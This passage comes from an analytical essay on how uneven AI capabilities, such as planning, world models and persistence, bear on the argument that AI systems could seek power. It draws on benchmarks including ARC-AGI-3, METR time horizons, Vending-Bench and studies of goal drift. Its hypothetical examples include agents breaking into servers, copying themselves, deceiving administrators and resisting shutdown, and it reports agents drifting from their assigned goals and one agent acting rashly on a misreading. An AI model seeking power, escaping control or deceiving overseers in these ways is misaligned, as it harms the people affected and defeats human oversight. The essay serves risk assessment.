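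They instead choose the abilities in advance. They rate how much each test question requires of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and then find the level at which a model starts to fail. They tested this method on kinds of task left out of the fitting. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly, the method identified the correctly answered one 73% to 85% of the time for 15 older models, compared with 50% for guessing.

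Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also started from a fixed list of ten broad abilities, taken from a leading theory of human cognition. They gave each ability 10 points and assessed two OpenAI models against the level of a well-educated adult. Omohundro, who proposed the "basic AI drives", is a co-author.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
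| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The row for storing memories illustrates the ADeLe Team's point. Neither model could retain anything new from one conversation to the next, so comparing them would not reveal that the ability exists. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited because it had no long-term memory, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

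The profile by Hendrycks and colleagues stops at the level of an educated adult, so it shows a system's weaknesses but not how far its strengths exceed human ones. Its weights also suit a definition of AGI better than an assessment of danger. Planning accounts for one point in a hundred, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99. GPT-5 received that point. They recognise that AGI and danger are different, and separately define "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such AI could arrive before or after AGI.

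### Four axes with people on them

To measure how uneven AI capabilities are relative to people's, researchers need to put people and models on the same scale. This is hard to do with Epoch AI's single scale because no one ranking of tests by difficulty fits both groups. Most people score nearly perfectly on simple visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the reverse pattern.

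In September 2026, researchers therefore published a version with four axes. They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract visual puzzles, including ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and very hard maths.
- Agentic capabilities covers long pieces of work, such as freelance projects and software repairs.
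- Legacy question-answering covers older tests that nobody has run on the latest models.

They placed nine groups of people on the axes, from average humans to committees of experts. By their estimate, the best models had passed every human group on the scientific axis. On the agentic axis, the models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists (educated people working outside their own field). On fluid intelligence, the models had probably passed average humans but were still behind experts. This profile is jagged in the strict sense, since the models' order of strengths differs from the human one. The four-axis version was also much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores that it had not used.

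The data behind it are thin, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Because of this, repeated runs split between two different sets of axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six, mostly on the agentic axis. In those four runs, the best models were about to pass every human group at agentic work but had not yet passed the average human at fluid intelligence. The evidence that current models have several distinct abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for how those abilities compare with people's.

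The researchers also forecast that, if the trend continued, the best models would match experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. Later scores offer a partial check. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The average human test-taker scored about 60%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, at least two members of the public solved each task, out of the two to ten who attempted it. A panel of ordinary people can therefore still do slightly better than the best model, but an average person does far worse.

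These scores are evidence against the four runs that put the best models below the average human, at least for this kind of puzzle. They can't be used to check the dates for experts, because the researchers had no expert scores on the puzzles that define the axis. The researchers instead inferred the experts' position from other tests and the assumption that experts are never worse than generalists. ARC-AGI-2 also has little room left to measure improvement, since GPT-6.2 Astra is about four points short of a perfect score.

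A model that does well on one puzzle benchmark can do badly on a similar one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to work out how an unfamiliar environment responds. ARC Prize lists the three models mentioned earlier at above 97% on ARC-AGI-3.

### A jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a single number for how uneven a model is. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ from that average. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. They cap z-scores at 3 and −3 so that one enormous strength cannot swamp everything else. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

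*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*_i − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *z*_i is the score on task *i*, and *z̄* is the model's average z-score. *J* is 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

A worked example compares two Google models on two tests. Entrants in the AIME, a maths competition with 15 questions, averaged 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two z-scores, or 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, for a *J* of 0.91. By this measure, the newer model was both more capable and smoother.

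Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and two tests can establish little. A perfect score on the AIME gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve at maths and plenty to improve at puzzles, which made some smoothing nearly inevitable. The comparison groups also differ, because people who enter maths competitions are much better at maths than the general public. Compared with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the cap of 3 in maths, and its *J* would have been about 2.0.

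The choice of tests can even reverse the trend. Suppose we add a test of remembering last month's work, and both models get the minimum score of −3. *J* rises to 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is then more jagged, because it is further above people at some things but equally far below them at remembering past work. We can therefore infer little about untested abilities from a trend towards smoothness on the tests that developers try to improve.

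*J* also doesn't show which skill is weak. A model with a z-score of 2 for planning and −1 for drawing has the same *J* as one with 2 for drawing and −1 for planning, though they differ greatly in how well they fit the power-seeking argument. The profile of scores is more useful than *J* for judging how well a model fits that argument.

### When a strong skill can replace a weak one

Even a full profile of a system's skills doesn't show how they combine. Skills are compensatory for a task if a strong one can make up for a weak one, just as a student who writes poor essays can still pass a course by doing well in the exam. They are non-compensatory if the task needs all of them at once, as driving needs both sight and control of the pedals.

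Statisticians model compensatory skills by adding them and converting the sum into a chance of success with an S-shaped curve. For non-compensatory skills, they convert each skill separately and multiply the resulting chances. The table shows the results for two equally important skills, on a scale where a skill level of 0 gives a 50% chance of success on a task that needs only that skill.

| Skill levels | Chance if compensatory | Chance if non-compensatory |
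|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 and −1 | 88% | 26% |
| 6 and −1 | 99% | 27% |
| 3 and 0 | 95% | 48% |

If skills are compensatory, the even agent in the first row and the uneven agent in the second are equally capable. If they are not, the uneven agent succeeds half as often as the even one. In that case, doubling the uneven agent's strong skill from 3 to 6 raises its chance of success by about one percentage point, while a small improvement in its weak skill nearly doubles that chance.

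The four-axis model uses a compensatory formula, in which strengths can make up for weaknesses, because the alternatives did worse. A non-compensatory version did not converge, and a mixed version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These failures may only show that there was too little data to fit a more complicated formula, so they don't establish that an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses.

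Benchmark totals can look compensatory even when the tasks inside them are not. If half the questions on a test need only algebra and half need only reading, a student who is excellent at algebra and hopeless at reading gets about 50%, and so does one who is middling at both. Skill at algebra makes up for poor reading in the total, but it doesn't help the student answer any of the reading questions. The four-axis researchers had only totals for whole benchmarks, not answers to individual questions, so they could not have seen the difference.

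An attempt to gain power succeeds only if the agent sees that power would help, forms a plan, carries it out, keeps to it and holds what it gains. Strength at one stage mostly can't make up for failure at another, so an agent that plans superbly but abandons the plan after an hour will still fail. Within a stage, there is often more than one way to succeed. An agent that cannot talk an administrator into giving it a password may be able to find a software flaw that makes the password unnecessary.

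## Planning with a poor model of the world

An agent that breaks into a server to gain computing power has to know what the server does, who looks after it and what they will do when they notice. This knowledge is part of its world model, its internal representation of how its surroundings work and respond to its actions. Planning is a separate skill. A planner searches for actions that lead to the goal according to the model, whether or not the model is right. A driver who is very good at finding short routes but has a twenty-year-old map may plan a route over a bridge that no longer exists.

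An agent that might seek power can be wrong about how the world works, for example by believing that a copy of its files on another machine will start running by itself. It can also misjudge its own abilities or how people will respond, perhaps by expecting an engineer to ignore an odd entry in a log.

### Better search can make things worse

Excellent planning does not always make up for a poor model of the world. Suppose an agent will try to take over a server only if it estimates at least a 60% chance of success. Every plan available to it has a 50% chance, but each estimate is independently as likely to be 20 percentage points too high as 20 points too low. If the agent can think of only one plan, there is a 50% chance that it will overestimate that plan's odds at 70% and make the attempt. The chance that it will overestimate at least one plan and make an attempt rises to 87.5% with three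 plans and 99.9% with ten.

The agent would never try if its model were accurate. With the faulty model, the better planner makes almost twice as many attempts as the worst planner, and half of them still fail. If some plans really were better than others, a wider search would also find more of the better ones. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were could allow for its errors by distrusting whichever plan looked best. In this example, then, the faulty model leads to recklessness only when the agent also misjudges how reliable its estimates are.

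### What competence implies about understanding

A poor model of the world limits how well an agent can plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. It has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ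 is 0.1, the agent achieves each goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best agent could.

The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a lever that opens a door with some probability *P*. We tell the agent to pull it 100 times and offer two ways to succeed: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent has to commit itself by first stepping left or right. A competent agent picks the likelier result. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 30. If its choice switches at around 40, it is acting as though the door opens about 40% of the time. The error in this estimate is at most

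√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the door opens half the time and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 24 percentage points at a depth of 11, 7.5 points at a depth of 101, and 2.4 points at a depth of 1,001. Even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one, the estimate is within about 7 points at a depth of 1,001. An agent that can achieve very long goals, even unreliably, must therefore encode a good model.

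The result allows larger relative errors about rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pulls, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101 might act as though it never opens, or as though it opens nearly six times as often as it does. For a system whose work is fixing software, an engineer arriving to switch it off in the middle of a job may be that rare.

Short goals require even less knowledge. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach on its next move while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Narrow goals also leave gaps, because the proof estimates each probability from goals that involve it. An agent competent only at goals about a code base has to encode how the code behaves, but it need not encode how the company's security team behaves.

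Richens and colleagues tested uneven agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. A few total failures are therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't understand its surroundings.

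The proof shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues caution that it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan, and they note that an agent may have a good model and still plan badly. A plain-language summary of the work under its other title, *General agents need world models*, goes further than the proof when it concludes that there is no capability without understanding. For the power-seeking argument, the main gap is that the theorem does not limit how often an agent with a poor model will try, only how often it can succeed.

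*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state. It also showed that the result holds for agents competent at a much smaller set of goals. But the proof requires goals that concern the real state of the world. If a goal concerns only what the agent observes, the agent can achieve it perfectly without knowing the state that produced the observations. Mollick's world-building agents, which learned to fix whatever showed in the screenshots, had a goal of this kind. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

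Even a good model of today's environment may not be enough, because people respond to a break-in by changing passwords, permissions and rules. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can cope with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues later showed that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an environment that stays the same. An agent could therefore be excellent at its job but plan poorly once people began to oppose it.

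### A puzzle solver that can't finish

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of skill without full understanding. Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each training example listed a scrambled board followed by a solving program's moves, and the model learned to predict the next move.

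The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the moves that the solving program would have played. It could not have done this by memorizing solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from completion, and another that was already solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. In each case, it assigned its first wrong move a probability of more than 97%.

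Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of being solved, so the model had seen almost no boards that close to the solution. People learn the rule that only a tile next to the gap can move, and they apply it to every board. The model had learned something that worked like this rule on scrambled boards but failed on nearly solved ones.

Some of the model's solutions run to dozens of moves, but this does not contradict Richens and colleagues, because the model has only one goal and reaches it only from the usual starting points. An agent that could turn any arrangement into any other would need to know the rules for all of them. Long plans alone therefore do not show that an agent understands its environment. It also has to succeed at varied goals from varied starting points.

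An AI system that had completed millions of office tasks but had never resisted a shutdown would be in a similar position if it tried to resist one. It might be as confident as usual even though its experience no longer applied. Bhatia's model is tiny and learned only by imitation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in large systems.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

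The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can build a world model of an unfamiliar environment from scratch. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out the controls and the goal without instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

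Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. People can solve all the games in that sense, though not everyone can solve every game. To score a level, testers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI used, then square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and testers stop it if it takes five times as many. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finished only the first level of a five-level game, at the slowest pace allowed, would score about 0.3%.

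In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which still scored under 1%. Their most common fault was that they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint. It never realised it should turn the bucket first and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

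In another game, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking and never recovered. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and sometimes named the right one but didn't commit to it, an error that doesn't lead to confident action on a wrong theory, as Opus's does.

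Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on that setup in November and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%. By September, the higher scores had removed most of the evidence available in March for the claim that AI systems could not seek power in unfamiliar surroundings because they could not work out how those surroundings behaved.

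Some of the original weakness came from the test setup rather than the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In that kind of setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Decoder attributes an earlier model's score of 7.8%, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. Nobody should rely on a weakness for safety, even briefly, if a developer can remove it by changing a few settings.

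GPT-6 Astra kept notes on a game's objects, rules and next steps in a compact code of its own. When it could also run programs, it wrote separate programs for the corridors, fights and moving patrols in a maze game, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. It was building a model of the game and checking it, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

AI agents may still differ from people in some ways. Liu, Warrier and Nguyen (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games and compared them with AI agents. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite one. This might help people find things they had not thought to look for, though AI agents with well-designed supporting software now score near the maximum on the public games.

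The games are also much simpler than an office or a data centre. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Unlike human guards, the patrols in the maze do not call a colleague, check the logs or change the locks. High scores are good evidence that current models can learn how an unfamiliar mechanism works, but little evidence about whether they can predict how people will respond.

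### An estimate of the weakest abilities

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues estimated several of these abilities separately in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They built on the ADeLe Team's method of rating what each question requires and finding the level at which a model starts to fail.

Prunty and colleagues had two AI models rate 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks against the researchers' own list of 18 abilities, on a scale of 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities the raters disagreed on and merged others that tended to occur together, which left eight. They then estimated a level on each of the eight for six Google and OpenAI models. The table gives the averages for five of the eight abilities.

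| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Instrumental reasoning here means working out cause and effect, and what part an object or person could play in reaching a goal. An agent would need it to see that power would help, but it is not a measure of power-seeking. Object permanence means knowing that things and people still exist when they are out of sight. An agent without it might forget about an administrator who had logged off.

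Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to combining excellent planning with a poor grasp of its surroundings. It scored 4.25 for planning and simulation, while the next best model scored 2.37, but instrumental reasoning and object permanence were among its weakest abilities. If these estimates are right, a developer can greatly improve a system's planning without improving its understanding of causes as much.

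The estimated ability levels may not be right. The models correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that need factual memory and 56.8% of those that need instrumental reasoning, yet the estimated levels for the two abilities are more than four points apart. Nearly every question needs both abilities, so the gap depends heavily on how the statistical model divides credit between them. Prunty and colleagues report that their three lowest estimates are also the hardest to separate from the others. They do not assume that a given level is equally hard for every ability, so a 4 for social cognition and a 1 for instrumental reasoning may not be as far apart as they look.

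The study also used text questions and tested models without tools, including small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini but none of the models that later did well on ARC-AGI-3. The low scores are a reason to test causal understanding separately in newer systems, but not evidence that those systems lack it.

### Misjudging people and itself

The tests of social cognition mostly involve working out what a character in a short story believes or feels. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model can pass such tests by recognising a familiar pattern, so the high score may not mean that AI systems understand people better than objects. Predicting whether a tired engineer will investigate an unexplained charge is a different task, and she may behave differently once she suspects a machine is trying to fool her.

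In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) list social reasoning among the abilities that the main AI benchmarks hardly measure. They think that developers make the most progress where data are plentiful, and that training data record what people did much more often than what they were thinking. If they are right, a system's errors about people's minds and about its own abilities, which are the hardest to see in text, could outlast its errors about how machines work.

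In one example of poor self-knowledge, leading models of late 2025 were asked to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but the positions were often impossible, with Black already in check on White's turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had loaded a chess library that could have verified them, but even after several failures it kept inventing positions instead of using the library.

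The agent had a strong skill that could have made up for its weak one, but it didn't recognise when to switch. This is a more basic failure than the inflated success estimates that Kaddour and colleagues found, because an overconfident agent can still change course when something goes wrong. Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to fix this fault. GPT-6 Astra's habit of comparing its predictions with the game suggests that some newer models do check themselves better, at least when every move brings a clear result. They would get no such feedback from a person who had become suspicious without showing it.

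### When a poor model protects people

Whether a poor model prevents power-seeking depends on what the agent gets wrong. The table gives an example of each case.

| Error about | No attempt | An attempt that fails | A more reckless attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the world works | It does not know that anyone can switch it off | It copies its files to a machine that cannot run them | It thinks a hospital's server is a spare test machine |
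| How people will respond | It expects them to notice everything | It tells a lie that no administrator would believe | It assumes that nobody will mind |
| Its own abilities | It doesn't realise how well it can hack | It starts a break-in that it lacks the skill to finish | It believes it can undo any damage |

A poor world model reliably prevents power-seeking only when it leaves out the connection between power and the goal. The chess program, for example, won't try to protect its power supply because its model doesn't include one. Excessive caution also prevents attempts to gain power, but less reliably, because one unexpected success could correct it.

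An agent may see that gaining power would help it reach its goal but get a detail wrong. It then has a motive to seek power and may act on it. Even if the attempt fails and there is no takeover, it can still do damage. For example, an agent that mistakes a hospital's server for a test machine can shut down a ward's records without gaining anything. An agent can also be reckless without a strong desire for power. It may go ahead because it expects no serious downside, even if it would give up at the first sign of one.

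An improvement in one kind of knowledge could therefore make a system more dangerous until the other kinds improve too. The ARC-AGI-3 results show fast progress in learning how mechanisms work, but there is little evidence on predicting people's responses, and the evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. If systems continue to learn about mechanisms first, they will understand what they could do with a server before they can reliably judge who will object to their taking it.

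## Keeping to one goal through a long task

An agent that understands a server well enough to take it over still has to do so, and may then have to keep the server running for months. That takes persistence, the ability to keep working effectively towards the same goal through a long task. An agent can lose persistence by becoming less effective while still pursuing the same goal, or by continuing to work well but towards a different one. Researchers have measured loss of effectiveness much more thoroughly than changes of goal.

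### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person two hours might take an agent half an hour.

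In March 2025, the best model on METR's chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 59 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), was published in November. According to a press account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months.

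METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, no larger than the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. In the newest suite, most of the human times are estimates.

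A time horizon also combines staying power and skill in one measure, since a ten-hour task may be hard because it has hundreds of steps or because one step is very difficult. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a reason to suspect that the number of steps was the main difficulty, since agents at the time often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for each one.

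### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, and that one failure ruins the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, much as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

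*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *S* is *H* × log₂(1/*S*). For a 99% success rate, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so an agent with a 20-hour horizon can manage only 0.0145 × 1,200 minutes, or about 17 minutes.

| Success rate needed | Longest task for an agent with a 20-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 26 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 2 minutes |
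| 99% | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | Under 2 minutes |

The lower rows matter most for an agent that gets only one chance. If one slip would alert the people who could switch it off, a 20-hour horizon is of little use to it. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

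METR's own data on GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, depart from Ord's model. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, Ord's model gives GPT-5 a success rate of 40% to 63%, so GPT-5 should pass all six attempts at no more than about 7% of these tasks and fail all six at no more than about 5%. GPT-5 actually passed all six at about a third of them and failed all six at another third. Near its horizon, success depended much more on which task it had than on luck. The 17 minutes in the table is therefore an average that may not describe any actual job. An agent could succeed almost every time at one kind of ten-hour task and fail almost every time at another kind that takes ten minutes.

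Length also matters less at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, an agent that completes half of all 30-minute tasks should complete 95% of the 2-minute ones.

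The failure rate can also change during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, then had them keep a simple running total over many turns. The models became more likely to make mistakes once their context contained their earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

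METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Even the 80% horizons depend on the curve fitted to the data. An analysis by METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

### Research jobs, freelance work and a vending machine

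Agents do much worse on real work than METR's tasks would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's agents perform on its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

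*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), an investor's attack on forecasts that extend METR's chart, compares such internal figures with what the chart implies. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's tasks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

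The OpenAI figures also fit badly with a constant failure rate. At such a rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, but Naam's figure is less than a third of that. Part of the difference may come from the adjustment. The rest is what we would expect if the agents could not do some short tasks at all, as GPT-5 could not do some of METR's.

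The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Its score is the share of projects on which judges find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The median project took a professional about eleven and a half hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and its failure rate is constant, it should complete 82% of tasks that take a professional eleven and a half hours.

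Weak persistence may not explain all of these failures. A client can reject a logo because it is ugly, even if the agent worked on it steadily. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its research and found none of the designs good enough to use, although it rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

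For power-seeking, results on the easier tasks may sometimes be the better guide. A stolen password either works or doesn't, and the agent finds out at once, as it does in most of METR's software tasks. Winning the trust of a board of directors is more like pleasing a client, where success is harder to judge. The gap between results on these two kinds of task suggests that agents can sustain a long technical attack well before they can sustain a long political one. Performance also varies within computer work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

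*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, comes closer to testing persistence alone. Agents ran a vending machine for months of simulated time. They ordered stock, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee, and no single step was difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with $500 and ended with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried. Yet every model had runs that collapsed. In one, the agent decided that the business had closed, saw that the fee was still being charged, and reported it to the FBI as a crime. The collapses did not coincide with the model's memory filling up.

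Andon Labs later built a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 in February 2026, up from about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make around $63,000. These agents gathered resources over a long period, as the power-seeking argument predicts, but only because someone had told them to. Such an effort can fail when a small early misreading goes uncorrected, as happened with the agent that wrote to the FBI, which acted on its mistake energetically and openly.

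### When the goal slips

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their opening instructions, then put them in a simulated trading job that pushed them towards a competing goal. Although every model drifted to some degree, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. As the record of the task grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns in it, and this tendency was correlated with drift.

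Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. These models mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But many of them drifted when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted, because they continued the behavior in its record.

This kind of drift looks more like habit than a new goal. It is some evidence against Bostrom's prediction that an agent will protect its current final goals, since these agents did not resist the change. But they may not have detected it. An agent can protect its goals only from changes it detects, and it is hard for an agent to detect its own drift.

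If an agent's goal drifts after a week, a plan that needs five years of steady purpose will fail. But the resources the agent gathered for the old goal remain useful for the new one. Money saved for a cello can also buy a plane ticket, and computing power is just as adaptable. An agent that repeats its own recent behaviour may even keep gathering resources after it has lost track of the reason, much as Mollick's agents kept adding rules to their manual.

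### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how capable AI systems will fail. They might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. To tell the two apart, the researchers ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

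Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

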